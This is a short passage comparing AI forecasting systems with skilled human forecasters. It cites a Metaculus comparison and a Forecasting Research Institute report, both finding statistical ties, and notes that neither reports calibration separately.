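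Comparisons with skilled human forecasters, rather than market prices, focus on overall accuracy. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.37 to 4.87, which is a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so it relies on a statistical extrapolation to newer questions. Neither analysis reports calibration separately for either side, so, as with classifiers D and E, the ties in accuracy do not show whether the people or the AI systems would gain more from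 recalibration.
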